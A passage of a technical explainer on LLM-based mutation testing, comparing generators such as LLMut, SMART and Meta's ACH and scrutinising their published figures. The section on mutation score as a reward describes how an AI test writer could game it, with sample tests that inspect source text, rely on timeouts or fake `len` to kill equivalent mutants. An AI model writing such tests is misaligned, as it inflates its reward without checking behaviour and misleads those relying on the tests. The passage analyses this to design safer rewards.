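A developer who adds one test to a small package therefore cannot tell whether the test helped if each run uses a new set of mutants. The simplest solution is to generate the mutants once and reuse them, which LLMorpheus makes easy by saving them to a file before the tests run. When the score is a reward, different attempts at a task also need the same mutants for a fair comparison. But a fixed set gives a test writer more chance to learn its quirks.

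Saving the mutants does not remove every source of variation. With CodeLlama 34B at temperature 0.25, zip-a-folder scored 96% in one run and 44% in the next. The first run had 69 timeouts and 4 survivors, and the second had 6 timeouts and 53 survivors. StrykerJS counts a timeout as a detection, so the drop in timeouts lowered the score. The cause was probably the way the tests ran rather than the quality of the mutants.

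### Other ways to generate mutants with a model

µBERT also fills gaps, but much smaller ones. As Degiovanni and Papadakis describe in *µBERT* (2022), it hides one token, such as a name or an operator, and uses CodeBERT, a small model trained on about 6.4 million programs, to predict what belongs there. It takes five predictions per token, so the five tokens of `res = a + b`, an example in *Efficient Mutation Testing via Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023), can yield up to 25 mutants. For `length` in `out.length`, the predictions shown in *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) are `total`, `length`, `size`, `count` and `value`. µBERT discards the correct prediction and any that do not compile. It never asks the model for a bug. The mutants are wrong guesses at the right code, which should look natural because CodeBERT has learned common programming patterns.

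*Learning to Construct Better Mutation Faults* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents LEAM, which learns from real bugs. LEAM is meant to improve on an earlier tool that wrote a whole faulty method one token at a time and could break the syntax. It first predicts which statements to change, then predicts a series of grammar rules that insert, modify or delete code. Because every step follows the programming language's grammar, the result always has valid syntax, though it can still fail to compile if, for instance, a value has the wrong type. A search procedure keeps several likely series of rules, so one method can yield several mutants.

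BugFarm uses one model to choose where to put a bug and another to write it. The first model assigns attention weights, which control how much each part of the code influences its output. BugFarm finds the statements with the least weight and prompts a language model to put bugs only there. According to *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), BugFarm aims to create bugs that are hard for other models to detect and repair. In the paper's example, BugFarm changed two low-weight statements, and the bug-detection and repair models failed on the result, though they easily handled one-line bugs from LEAM and µBERT. But a bug that is hard for a model to detect is not necessarily hard for a test to catch, since a test checks what the program does.

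LLMut, the prompt designed by Wang and colleagues, lets the language model choose where to make changes. It supplies a whole Java method and asks for about one mutant per line, a number based on PIT's average of 1.15. It also includes six real bugs as examples. One replaces the loop condition `!queue.isEmpty()` with `true`, and another swaps the two arguments of a function call. The researchers drew the examples at random from QuixBugs, a set of 40 small buggy programs, keeping only those that differed in kind from the ones already chosen. On real Java bugs, LLMut had a higher detection rate than a Java version of LLMorpheus. The examples could encourage the model to repeat the same few kinds of mistake, which a test writer might then learn.

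### Changing what the program is meant to do

While all these methods start from the program's code, Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2025), in *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, start from a written description of the program's task. They hide one word of the description at a time and use BERT, a small language model, to predict a replacement. GPT-3.5 then writes a new program from each altered description. In a second method, GPT-3.5 writes ten programs from the original description, and any mistakes it makes become the mutants.

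One description asks for a function that sorts the values at a list's even positions, counting from zero, and leaves the rest in place. For the list [5, 6, 3, 4], the correct result is [3, 6, 5, 4]. Changing one "even" to "odd" in the description led GPT-3.5 to write a mutant with two faults. It sorts the values at the odd positions instead, which is a misunderstanding of the task, and it puts them in the wrong places, which is an ordinary coding mistake. It returns [5, 3, 4, 6], whereas sorting the odd positions correctly would give [5, 4, 3, 6].

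Changing a word in a description does not always produce a faulty program. GPT-3.5 wrote 2,144 compilable programs from altered descriptions, and 620 of them passed every test.

Hamidi and colleagues report that intent-based mutation reveals 23% more faults than traditional mutation. The "faults" are mutants, and the "traditional" method is µBERT, not a rule-based tool. For each of 29 small Java problems, they combined the killable mutants from µBERT and both intent-based methods, then removed the subsumed ones. They selected tests at random until the tests had killed all of one generator's mutants, then measured how much of the combined set those tests killed. They repeated this 100 times for each generator.

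The figure comes from the tests selected with µBERT, which killed 77% of the combined set and so missed 23%. The tests selected with altered descriptions killed 81.7% and missed about 18%, so their actual advantage is less than five percentage points.

Even that comparison is biased towards the altered descriptions, because they supplied an average of 53% of the combined set, against 40% for µBERT, and the tests selected for a generator kill all of its own mutants by design. The experiment is good evidence that changing the description produces different mutants from changing a token, but it did not measure whether the resulting tests find more real bugs.

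## Fifteen generator setups compared on 851 Java bugs

*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, which began as *An Exploratory Study on Using Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024), tested 15 setups on the same 851 Java bugs to find out which mutants best stand in for real faults. Each setup is either a mutation tool or a prompting method paired with a language model. Wang and colleagues compared their LLMut prompt with PIT, Major, µBERT, LEAM, BugFarm and LLMorpheus.

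Of the 851 bugs, 605 come from Defects4J and 246 from ConDefects, a collection of faulty programs written for the AtCoder programming contests. The researchers placed the mutants within three lines of each bug, so the experiment compares the kinds of change that generators make, with their locations mostly fixed in advance. Developers who run a mutation tool can't choose locations this way, because they don't know where the next bug will be.

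### Detection, coupling and the Ochiai coefficient

The study uses three measures of how well mutants match real bugs. Two of them, the real-bug detection rate and the coupling rate (the share of mutants that are coupled), count a mutant as coupled if it fails at least one triggering test, regardless of which other tests it fails.

The Ochiai coefficient takes those other tests into account. If F_m is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and F_b the set that fail on the real bug, then

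Ochiai = |F_m ∩ F_b| / √(|F_m| × |F_b|)

The value is 1 when exactly the same tests fail on both and 0 when no test fails on both. For the boundary bug in `fee`, where a programmer wrote `>` instead of `>=`, only the test at 50 fails. The mutants from the shipping example compare with it as follows:

| Source | Mutant | Failing tests | Coupled | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | `>=` becomes `>` | 50 | yes | 1 |
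| Rule | 50 becomes 51 | 50 | yes | 1 |
| Rule | 0 becomes 1 | 50, 80 | yes | 1/√2 = 0.71 |
| Rule | `>=` becomes `<` | 20, 50, 80 | yes | 1/√3 = 0.58 |
| Rule | 5 becomes 6 | 20 | no | 0 |
| Language model | swaps the two fees | 20, 50, 80 | yes | 1/√3 = 0.58 |
| Language model | the other three | none | no | 0 |

Both sources detect the bug, since each has a coupled mutant. The coupling rate is 80% for the rules and 25% for the language model, and the average Ochiai coefficients are 0.66 and 0.14. These averages count a surviving mutant as zero, although the formula gives 0/0. Equivalent mutants always survive, so they lower the averages too.

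Wang and colleagues average the coefficient over each bug's mutants and then over the bugs, so a bug with hundreds of mutants doesn't outweigh one with five. Chen and colleagues' probabilistic coupling is similar but more lenient in two ways. It ignores triggering tests that the mutant passes, so if a bug has four triggering tests and a mutant fails one of them and no other test, probabilistic coupling is 1 and Ochiai is 1/√4, or 0.5. It also counts only the best mutant for each bug.

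### A headline that changed with each version

The main finding has always been that language models detect more real bugs than existing tools, but the size of the advantage has moved a good deal:

| Version | Language models | Existing tools | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early preprint | 93% | 74% | 19 |
| Later preprint | 79.1% | 41.6% | 37.5 |
| Latest preprint | 76.47% | 44.15% | 32.3 |
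| Journal article | 77.4% | 41.6% | 35.8 |

The latest preprint also gives 41.64% for the rule-based tools elsewhere, so it has two values for the same quantity. The journal article, by Wang, Chen, Deng and colleagues in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, uses the lower value and describes the result as a 1.8-fold improvement.

The 41.64% is an average weighted by the number of mutants. PIT made 340,728 mutants and Major made 20,831, so PIT accounts for 94% of the average. Major on its own detected 66.9% of the bugs. Working backwards, PIT must have detected about 40%:

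(340,728 × 40.1% + 20,831 × 66.9%) / 361,559 ≈ 41.6%

This weighting is hard to justify, because a detection rate is a share of bugs, not mutants, and both tools ran on the same 851 bugs. A plain average of the two rates would be 53.5%. Running both tools would detect at least 66.9% of the bugs, because adding PIT's mutants to Major's cannot reduce the number detected. The gap between the tools is also surprising, since PIT made 16 times as many mutants.

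The language-model average hides as much variation as the rule-based one. Here is Major, the better of the two rule-based tools, next to the two main prompting methods:

| Generator | Bugs detected | Detected with equal numbers of mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| LLMorpheus | about 69% | 67.5–68.5% |
| LLMut | up to 91.1% | up to 89.2% |

LLMorpheus is about two points ahead of Major in the main comparison but slightly behind it when each generator has the same number of mutants. Major's detection rate seems to be higher with fewer mutants, which would be impossible if the data were the same, so the two columns must rest on slightly different data. LLMut is clearly ahead in both columns, and its best setup leads Major by 24 points and LLMorpheus by 22. The choice between two ways of prompting a model therefore matters about as much as the choice between a model and a set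 of rules.

Two design differences could explain this. LLMut lets the model change any line, whereas LLMorpheus can't reproduce a bug in an ordinary assignment or a returned constant. LLMut's prompt also includes examples of real bugs, though the researchers found no significant difference between using five examples and using ten.

The comparison with equal numbers of mutants is the fairest of these for choosing a generator, because every mutant requires a test run. In that comparison, a language model's advantage over rules is either about 20 percentage points or zero, depending on the prompt.

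### Bugs that the models may have seen before

Defects4J has been public since 2014, and its bugs come from open-source projects whose history is also public. A model's training data may therefore include both the faulty version of a method and the fix. When a researcher shows the model the fixed version and asks for a bug, it can reproduce the historical one from its training data. That mutant would have a perfect Ochiai coefficient, but the result would be weak evidence of how the model performs on a company's private code. This problem, called data leakage, doesn't affect rule-based tools because they have no training data.

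Wang and colleagues included ConDefects to limit the problem. The generators detected these shares of its 246 bugs:

| Generator | ConDefects bugs detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 138 | 56% |
| LLMorpheus | 124–128 | 50–52% |
| LLMut with GPT-4o | 208 | 85% |

LLMut's lead over Major is about 21 points on Defects4J and 28 on ConDefects, where it should be smaller if memory explained it. The Defects4J rates are calculated by subtracting the ConDefects bugs from the totals. LLMut with GPT-4o detected 89.9% of all 851 bugs, which works out to about 92% of those in Defects4J, compared with about 71% for Major.

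LLMorpheus detected roughly 76% of the Defects4J bugs, five percentage points more than Major, but it detected a smaller share than Major on ConDefects. Leakage could explain the change, but so could the type of program. The contest solutions in ConDefects are short algorithmic programs, which probably contain more arithmetic than a large library and fewer of the calls that LLMorpheus targets.

The researchers also looked for mutants whose text exactly matches the real bug. On ConDefects, Major had the most exact matches of any generator. Major is rule-based and can't have memorised anything, so an exact match is weak evidence of leakage. Some contest bugs are evidently just a wrong operator or constant, which a rule will eventually produce. A lack of exact matches isn't strong evidence against leakage either, because a model that has memorised roughly what went wrong in a method could generate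 a different version of the same mistake.

ConDefects is a better check than Defects4J, but its programs are also public, so the training data of later models may include them. The most convincing test would use bugs that programmers made after the model's training ended, in code that was never public.

### Mutants that break too many tests

A mutant counts as coupled if it shares at least one failing test with the real bug. Wang and colleagues also sorted the mutants by how closely their failing tests match the bug's. In the strictest category, a mutant fails all the tests that trigger the bug and no others. This category includes 10.1% of PIT's mutants, 9.6% of Major's, and about 6% to 12% of the language-model mutants, depending on the setup.

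By this standard, rule-based and language-model generators score almost the same. Much of the language models' lead in coupling comes from mutants that fail a triggering test but also fail tests that the buggy code passes.

Such mutants differ from most historical bugs, which the existing tests missed, so a developer later had to add or strengthen a test. Those existing tests would have caught a mutant that breaks many tests besides the new one. For example, with only the tests at 20 and 80, the shop's suite misses the boundary bug but kills the mutant that swaps the two fees. That mutant is coupled to the bug because the missing test at 50 would also kill it. But a developer looking at the surviving mutants would get no hint from it that the boundary needs a test.

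Just and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only mutants that the rest of the suite had missed. Their 73% for Major is therefore not comparable with the 66.9% here, especially since they did not limit the mutants to the lines around the bug.

Loose coupling can also happen by chance, especially when a program has few tests and each test runs most of the code. Take a contest program with 26 tests, five of which fail on the real bug. Suppose a mutant has nothing to do with the bug and fails five tests at random. The probability that it fails at least one of the bug's five is

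1 − C(21, 5) / C(26, 5) = 1 − 20,349 / 65,780 ≈ 69%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests from n. With 250 tests and one triggering test, the probability is 5/250, or 2%. In the first case the expected Ochiai coefficient is only 0.19, so this measure is much less easily fooled. Real failures are not random, and the calculation shows only how large the effect could be. But the suite sizes are realistic. Among the bugs in a later study by some of the same researchers, those in ConDefects have 26 tests on average and those in Defects4J have 250. Every generator in that study has a higher coupling rate on ConDefects.

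The strictest category also has a weakness, which is that it excludes mutants that imitate a bug closely but not perfectly. If a bug has ten triggering tests, a mutant that fails nine of them and no others doesn't qualify. The Ochiai coefficient is more informative for such bugs because it gives the mutant 9/√(9 × 10), or 0.95.

The measures therefore support different claims about realism. A high detection rate means that a generator rarely leaves a bug without a related mutant. The coupling rate indicates how much of the testing effort goes into related mutants. Only the strict category and the Ochiai coefficient measure whether a mutant fails the way the bug did, and none of the measures compares the code itself.

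Loosely coupled mutants have some value when a test writer is rewarded for its mutation score, but a test that checks an ordinary input kills many of them. The writer can therefore get most of the reward before it writes the unusual test that would have found the bug.

### What the extra detection costs

Language models produce a larger share of useless mutants than rule-based tools do. The journal article reports that their mutants fail to compile more often, by 25.9 percentage points. The rate of duplicates is 7.1 points higher, and the rate of equivalent mutants, estimated from a hand-checked sample, is 2.6 points higher.

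The first two problems mainly waste time and money, because a tool can filter out the affected mutants before it computes the score. They also leave fewer usable mutants per prompt, which is one reason to compare generators by what remains after filtering.

The share of mutants that compile depends heavily on the code being mutated. When the same later study ran both methods with GPT-4o, 59% of LLMorpheus's mutants and 83% of LLMut's compiled on Defects4J, compared with more than 99% for each on ConDefects. Each ConDefects program is a contest solution in a single small file, so the prompt can include all the relevant code. In a large project, the prompt usually contains only one method, so the model may use names or types that the project doesn't define.

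### SMART: showing the model a bug like the one it should write

LLMut gives a model the same six example bugs for every program. The later paper *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents SMART, a four-step method that looks for examples similar to the code being mutated.

1. SMART cuts the method into chunks. Each `if`, loop or `try` block becomes a chunk, together with the variable declarations just before it. Any remaining consecutive lines form chunks of their own, so every line belongs to exactly one.
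2. It converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the code, and searches 130,000 real bugs and their fixes for the six with the nearest vectors.
3. It sends the model the whole method, the chunk and the six examples, and asks for as many mutants as the chunk has lines. Each mutant may change only one line of the chunk.
4. The model that answers has had extra training, known as fine-tuning, on 13,760 mutants coupled to real bugs.

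In one example, the chunk counts the rows of a dataset in a charting program. SMART retrieved a bug from other code in which a programmer had confused rows with columns. The model then changed `dataset.getRowCount()` to `dataset.getColumnCount()`. Just and colleagues could think of no suitable operator for this kind of mix-up between a program's own methods.

SMART's fine-tuning data comes from the 851-bug study and includes mutants from Major, µBERT and LEAM as well as from larger language models. SMART therefore learned partly from rule-based mutants, though only from those that a triggering test kills. To avoid leakage, the researchers took the training mutants from two Defects4J projects and left both out of the evaluation. The retrieval collection also excludes any project that shares its name with one in the benchmarks. Exact matches with the real bugs made up 1.9% to 2.6% of the mutants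 on Defects4J and less than 0.3% on ConDefects. The researchers acknowledge that the underlying models may still have seen the bugs in their original training.

#### Where the 35-point gain comes from

The evaluation covers 1,991 bugs, 701 from Defects4J and 1,290 from ConDefects. Wang, Deng and colleagues report detection rates of 92.61% for SMART, 57.86% for LLMut and 31.99% for LLMorpheus.

These averages are also weighted by the number of mutants. They cover both benchmarks and, for SMART and LLMut, six language models. With every bug and every model weighted equally, the detailed results give about 92% for SMART, 40% for LLMut and 26% for LLMorpheus. Weighting by mutants favours LLMut here because the models that returned the most mutants with its prompt also detected the most bugs.

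Much of the gain comes from models that returned few usable mutants when given LLMut's prompt. GPT-4o is the extreme case. Asked for 46,873 mutants of the Defects4J programs, it returned 6,519 that the researchers could parse, or 13.9%. On ConDefects it returned 5.7%, fewer than two mutants per bug. Its mutants detected 29.9% of the Defects4J bugs and 7.4% of the ConDefects bugs. In the 851-bug study, a prompt and model with the same names detected 89.9% of bugs overall.

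Part of the difference must come from where the mutants were placed. The earlier study concentrated them around the bug. The later one targeted whole methods, which average 34 lines in Defects4J, and many bugs involve more than one method. Nine mutants per bug, spread over that much code, will often miss the faulty line. Still, a fall this large shows how much a published detection rate depends on the details of the experiment. With chunks and retrieved examples but no fine-tuning, GPT-4o generated 17,579 mutants on Defects4J, which detected 89.4% of the bugs.

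A better way to judge SMART is to look at a model that answered both prompts well. The largest open model in the study, Qwen-2.5 32B, produced nearly the same number of Defects4J mutants with each:

| Qwen-2.5 32B | LLMut, Defects4J | SMART, Defects4J | LLMut, ConDefects | SMART, ConDefects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants generated | 23,708 | 23,083 | 25,265 | 20,828 |
| Compilable | 79% | 83% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
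| Not duplicates | 85% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| Bugs detected | 78% | 93% | 81% | 95% |
| Coupling rate | 37% | 43% | 66% | 72% |
| Average Ochiai | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Bugs with a close match | 278 | 300 | 730 | 712 |
| Mutation score | 67% | 76% | 81% | 87% |

SMART detects about 15 more bugs in every hundred than LLMut, and the gain doesn't come from generating more mutants. SMART seems to produce related mutants for bugs where LLMut produced none. But the number of bugs with a close match (an Ochiai coefficient of at least 0.8) is only slightly higher on Defects4J and is lower on ConDefects.

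(The paper defines a close match by a bug's average coefficient over all its mutants. That can't be how the researchers counted. If 300 of the 701 bugs averaged at least 0.8, the overall average would be above 0.34, and it is 0.29. The count probably refers to each bug's best mutant.)

The higher mutation scores show that SMART's mutants are easier for the existing tests to kill than LLMut's. This could be because SMART generates fewer equivalent mutants or more obvious faults. Wang, Deng and colleagues warn against treating a high mutation score as a sign of good mutants.

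Smaller models gain much more from SMART. Switching Qwen-2.5 7B from LLMut's prompt to SMART raised the number of mutants it returned on Defects4J from 7,623 to 19,971, the share of bugs it detected from 45% to 94%, and the number of bugs it closely matched from 103 to 275. A small fine-tuned model can therefore do about as well as one more than four times its size.

#### Chunks matter more than examples

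The researchers also tested the parts of SMART separately, and chunking brought the largest improvement. Retrieval helped considerably on its own but added little once the method was split into chunks. This fits the pattern in the table, because a model that has to mutate every chunk can't skip the part of the method where the bug was, so it detects more bugs even if its individual mutants are hardly more realistic. Across all models, the weighted coupling rate rose only from 53.12% to 54.94%.

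Fine-tuning could improve the results more directly, because the researchers selected the training mutants by coupling, the same criterion they later used to evaluate SMART. The training and evaluation bugs come from different projects, so this is not leakage, but it does mean the models learned to achieve loose coupling. One of them, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, returned seven times as many mutants after fine-tuning. Its coupling rate on Defects4J fell from 46% to 40%, while its detection rate rose from 25% to 93%.

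Chunking is also the main source of overhead. Wang, Deng and colleagues report that SMART uses an average of 979 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per query, 37% more than LLMut's 716. SMART also sends 4.6 queries for each method, while LLMut sends one, so it uses about 4,500 tokens per method, six times as many as LLMut. Fine-tuning takes four to 21 hours, depending on the model, but is done only once. Retrieval adds 6.5 seconds per bug.

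#### Do better mutants find bugs sooner?

One experiment uses the mutants to order tests, which measures their usefulness more directly than coupling does. When a suite takes hours to run, developers want to start with the tests most likely to find a bug. A simple method runs the test that kills the most mutants first, then the test that kills the most of the remaining mutants, and so on. If the mutants resemble real bugs, this order should also move the tests that trigger those bugs closer to the front.

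The usual score for such an order runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how early the first triggering test appears. A score of 0.87 means the test comes roughly 13% of the way through the suite. With Qwen-2.5 32B on Defects4J, SMART's mutants scored 0.87 and LLMut's 0.82. On ConDefects, LLMut's scored slightly higher, 0.88 to 0.87, even though SMART had detected far more of the bugs there. Extra coupled mutants evidently don't always help to place a triggering test earlier.

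SMART did better than LLMut on both benchmarks at fault localization, a related task that uses mutants to guess which line of a program is faulty. With the same model, one standard method ranked the faulty line first for 129 Defects4J bugs using SMART's mutants and 107 using LLMut's. On ConDefects the numbers were 132 and 106.

Wang, Deng and colleagues did not run PIT or Major in any of these experiments. SMART's 92.61% is therefore not comparable with the 41.6% for rule-based tools, which comes from different bugs, with mutants placed close to the fault. Nobody has yet measured how far SMART is ahead of Major when both are given whole methods and the same number of mutants.

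## Equivalent mutants: hand-checked samples and Meta's automatic filter

The SMART evaluation, like the 851-bug study before it, leaves equivalent mutants in the mutation score, because Wang and colleagues consider their share "typically negligible in practice". No algorithm can find them all, as a short program shows:

```python
def f():
    run(P)
    return 5    # the mutant returns 6
```

If the program P finishes, `f` returns 5 and its mutant returns 6. If P runs forever, neither returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent. An algorithm that could always detect equivalence could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

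Many cases are still easy to decide. A person can see that truncating the total never changes the shipping fee. A compiler can also identify some equivalent mutants, because two programs that compile to identical machine code must behave identically. For the rest, researchers read samples by hand, train a model to recognise equivalents, or ignore the problem.

Equivalence has to be judged against what the program should do, whether or not the tests detected a difference. Treating every survivor as equivalent and dropping it from the score can hide missing tests. For the four language-model mutants of `fee`, this would leave only the one that the tests killed and raise the score from 25% to 100%, hiding two missing tests. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which uses mutants to measure how often automatic checks let defects through, warns against treating all survivors as equivalent.

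### Hand-checked samples

For each of their 15 setups, Wang and colleagues drew a random sample of 94 to 97 mutants that compiled, 1,437 in all. The projects' tests killed 860 of them, and two of the researchers independently examined the other 577. Some were hard to judge. When a mutant replaced an integer with a call to an inherited method, for example, they had to check the parent class to see whether the method always returned that integer. The process took each researcher about 13 hours, or roughly 80 seconds per surviving mutant.

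Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.8, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Since only about 60 of the mutants were equivalent, a kappa of 0.8 implies that the two initially disagreed on roughly 20. They settled these by discussion.

| Generator | Equivalent mutants in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PIT | 1 of 97 | 1.0% |
| Major | 2 of 96 | 2.1% |
| LEAM | 2 of 96 | 2.1% |
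| µBERT | 3 of 94 | 3.2% |
| BugFarm and LLMorpheus, two models each | 3 to 5 of 96 | 3.1–5.2% |
| LLMut, six of its seven models | 3 to 6 of 96 | 3.1–6.3% |
| LLMut with StarChat | 10 of 94 | 10.6% |

The paper gives µBERT's rate as 6.4%, which would be 6 of 94, so either the count or the rate is wrong. The tests killed only 26 of the 97 mutants in PIT's sample (27%) but 54% of PIT's mutants overall, and a random sample would almost never differ that much.

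These samples are too small to rank the generators by their rate of equivalent mutants. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 7% for Major and about 0.6% to 9% for LLMut with GPT-4o (3 of 96). Even the gap between PIT's one equivalent mutant and the six from LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence of a difference, because two generators with the same true rate would show a gap at least that large about 12% of the time.

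In the pooled samples, the rule-based tools PIT and Major have 3 equivalent mutants out of 193 (1.6%), and the 11 language-model setups have 52 out of 1,054 (4.9%). If the true rates were equal, the rule-based tools would have this few equivalents only about 2% of the time. The latest preprint's own averages, weighted by the number of mutants, are 1.10% for the rule-based tools and 4.74% for the language-model setups.

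The pooled sample also puts the rate of equivalent mutants among rule-based mutants below about 4.5%, which is low compared with earlier work. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4% to 39%. The rate evidently depends on the programs and the mutation operators, so one study's figure may not apply to another.

### Equivalents among the survivors

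A developer who wants to improve a test suite looks only at the mutants that survive. Suppose a share e of all mutants is equivalent and the tests kill a share s. The survivors make up 1 − s of the total and include every equivalent mutant, so

share of survivors that are equivalent = e / (1 − s)

For Major, this is 0.021 / (1 − 0.52), or about 4%. For LLMut with GPT-4o, it is 0.031 / (1 − 0.74), or about 12%. Wang and colleagues also drew separate samples of survivors, which makes it possible to check these predictions:

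| Generator | Killed | Predicted share of survivors | Equivalents found among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 54% | 2% | 3 of 96 (3%) |
| Major | 52% | 4% | 4 of 96 (4%) |
| LLMorpheus with GPT-4o | 75% | 17% | 11 of 95 (12%) |
| LLMut with GPT-4o | 74% | 12% | 11 of 95 (12%) |
| LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 25% | 12 of 95 (13%) |

In the eight setups that used a GPT-4o or DeepSeek model, the survivor samples contained 9 to 13 equivalent mutants out of about 95. Where the prediction is too high, the general sample probably happened to include a few extra equivalents.

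The survivor samples are the better guide because they contain more equivalents. Multiplying their rates by 1 − s gives an overall rate of 2.0% for Major, 3.0% for LLMut with GPT-4o and 3.2% for LLMut with DeepSeek-V3. LLMut's rate is therefore only about one percentage point higher than Major's among all mutants, but nearly three times as high among survivors. Much of the gap among survivors arises because the tests kill more of LLMut's mutants, leaving fewer killable ones, so equivalents make up a larger share of those that remain.

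Equivalent mutants also make up a larger share of the survivors as a test suite improves. If 3% of all mutants are equivalent, they make up 12% of the survivors when the tests kill 74% of the mutants, 30% when the tests kill 90% and 60% when the tests kill 95%.

Most of the survivors in these samples point to missing tests. For LLMut with GPT-4o, 53 of the 84 non-equivalent survivors (63%) were in code that no test ran, compared with 42 of 92 (46%) for Major. A coverage tool would have found those gaps without any mutants. In more than half of LLMorpheus's non-equivalent survivors, by contrast, the tests ran the mutated code but the change did not affect the program's state. Killing those mutants requires better-chosen inputs.

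### What equivalents do to a reward

When the mutation score is used as a reward, equivalent mutants lower the maximum reward. If the formula gives 0.2 for valid tests and 0.8 for the score, a suite that kills every non-equivalent mutant earns 0.2 + 0.8(1 − e), where e is the fraction of mutants that are equivalent. For the four language-model mutants of `fee`, the maximum is 0.8 rather than 1. The lower maximum does little harm by itself if training compares several attempts on the same mutants, because every attempt loses the same amount.

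The greater danger is that a test writer will find a way to exceed the ceiling. No test of behaviour can kill an equivalent mutant, but a test can check something else, such as the source code:

```python
def test_fee():
    assert "int(" not in inspect.getsource(fee)
```

This test passes on the reference program and fails on the mutant that truncates the total, so a scoring program would record a kill. A test that compared the entire source text with the original would kill all nine mutants of `fee` without checking any prices. A strict time limit could also kill an equivalent mutant that runs more slowly, and requiring tests to pass on the reference program would not prevent any of these kills.

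Other tests of this kind look more legitimate. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python mutant that changes `len(unknown) == 0` to `len(unknown) <= 0`. The mutant is equivalent because a length is never negative, but a test could kill it by replacing Python's `len` with a fake version that returns −1. Another mutant changes the maximum number of splits in `doc.split('\n', 1)[0]` from 1 to 2. The code uses only the first piece, which is the same either way, but a test could kill the mutant by passing a fake string object that requires the second argument to be 1. Such a test would also fail if a developer made the same harmless change.

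Known equivalents can help catch such tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks for AI agents. They generate mutants of each correct solution, and if a mutant they have labelled equivalent fails a test, they conclude that the test is too specific. It might, for instance, demand the exact wording of an error message. A language model then rewrites the test to accept both the solution and the mutant. A reward program could likewise give no credit to a test that fails on a known equivalent.

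### How Meta generates and filters mutants

Meta's system, ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener), uses mutants to write tests for a particular concern. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, report on its use for privacy between October and December 2024. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, did all the work, with a different prompt for each of three steps:

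1. The model receives a Kotlin class, its existing tests and the code change from an earlier privacy bug. It rewrites each method to contain a typical bug that violates privacy in a similar way, and marks the changed code with comments. ACH keeps the result only if it builds and passes the existing tests.
2. A second prompt shows the model both versions of the class and asks whether they always do exactly the same thing. If the answer is no, the model must explain how their behaviour can differ.
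3. If the versions appear to differ, a third prompt asks for extra tests that pass on the original and fail on the mutant. ACH runs the tests to confirm this before an engineer reviews them.

From 10,795 classes, ACH obtained 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests. Of these, 2,246 (25%) were identical to the original code. The judge classified another 1,016 (11%) as equivalent and gave no answer for 1,173 (13%). The remaining 4,660 went on to the third step, which produced 571 tests.

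Foster and colleagues contrast ACH's 25% with the 10% to 15% equivalent rates they consider typical of rule-based tools. But ACH's figure is a share of the mutants that survived the tests, while the rule-based figures are shares of all mutants. If the tests killed half of the rule-based mutants, equivalents would make up 20% to 30% of the survivors. Identical copies of the original code are also easy to remove by comparing the text.

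#### What the judge contributes

To evaluate the judge, the researchers examined 381 mutants by hand, excluding identical copies, and found that 137 (36%) were equivalent. In 93 of these, the model had only added comments. One comment described a bug in which the code no longer checked whether a user was inactive, but the code was unchanged. The other 44 equivalents make up 15% of the 288 mutants whose code did change, close to the 10% to 14% among surviving mutants in Wang and colleagues' study.

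Misleading comments also caused the judge to make mistakes, so the researchers added a step that removes new comments before comparing the text. In their results below, precision is the share of flagged mutants that are equivalent, and recall is the share of equivalent mutants that the system flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, leaving out unsure answers | 0.97 | 0.44 |
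| Judge alone, counting unsure as equivalent | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Plus a check for identical code | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Plus removal of added comments | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The counts behind the last row are inconsistent. For three of the four platforms, they list the newly caught equivalents as correctly identified *non-equivalent* mutants. Correcting this gives a precision of about 0.93 and a recall of 0.97, so the error hardly matters.

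The judge's accuracy matters more on mutants that simple text comparison cannot settle. Removing comments reduced the number of missed equivalents from 72 to 8, so the judge must have caught 36 of the 44 equivalents whose code had changed, a recall of 0.82. It also raised 17 false alarms, for a precision of 36/53, or 0.68, on these mutants. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their high overall figures owe more to the kind of mutants ACH produces than to the judge's skill. Only 10 of the 381 mutants took the human assessor noticeably longer to decide.

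Their definition of equivalence also makes the task easier. They use weak killing, under which any change to the program's state is enough to kill a mutant. By that standard, the truncation mutant of `fee` would not count as equivalent, although no test of the fee can kill it. The usual definition would therefore give at least as many equivalents.

These errors do Meta little harm. Engineers see only tests that have already killed a mutant, so an equivalent mutant that gets past the filter wastes computing time but not engineers' time. A false alarm is worse because ACH discards a mutant that could have led to a useful test. In trials with WhatsApp and Messenger engineers, reviewers accepted 140 of 191 tests (73%). Of the tests they rated, they considered 36% relevant to privacy. Of all 571 tests, 277 covered no new lines, so a tool that selected tests only by coverage would have rejected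 them.

Mistakes in detecting equivalent mutants matter more when the mutants are used for a training reward. Undetected equivalent mutants lead to rewards for tests that check something other than behaviour, and wrongly discarding mutants as equivalent may remove the subtle ones that a test writer could learn most from.

### How well models recognise equivalents

Shu and colleagues compared 13 language models with older methods on MutantBench, a collection of rule-based mutants with known labels. They used half of the 3,302 Java pairs and 1,088 C pairs for training and the other half for testing. Their scores average the results for equivalent and non-equivalent mutants, which makes it hard to see how many equivalents a method finds. Working backwards from the published precision and recall gives these counts:

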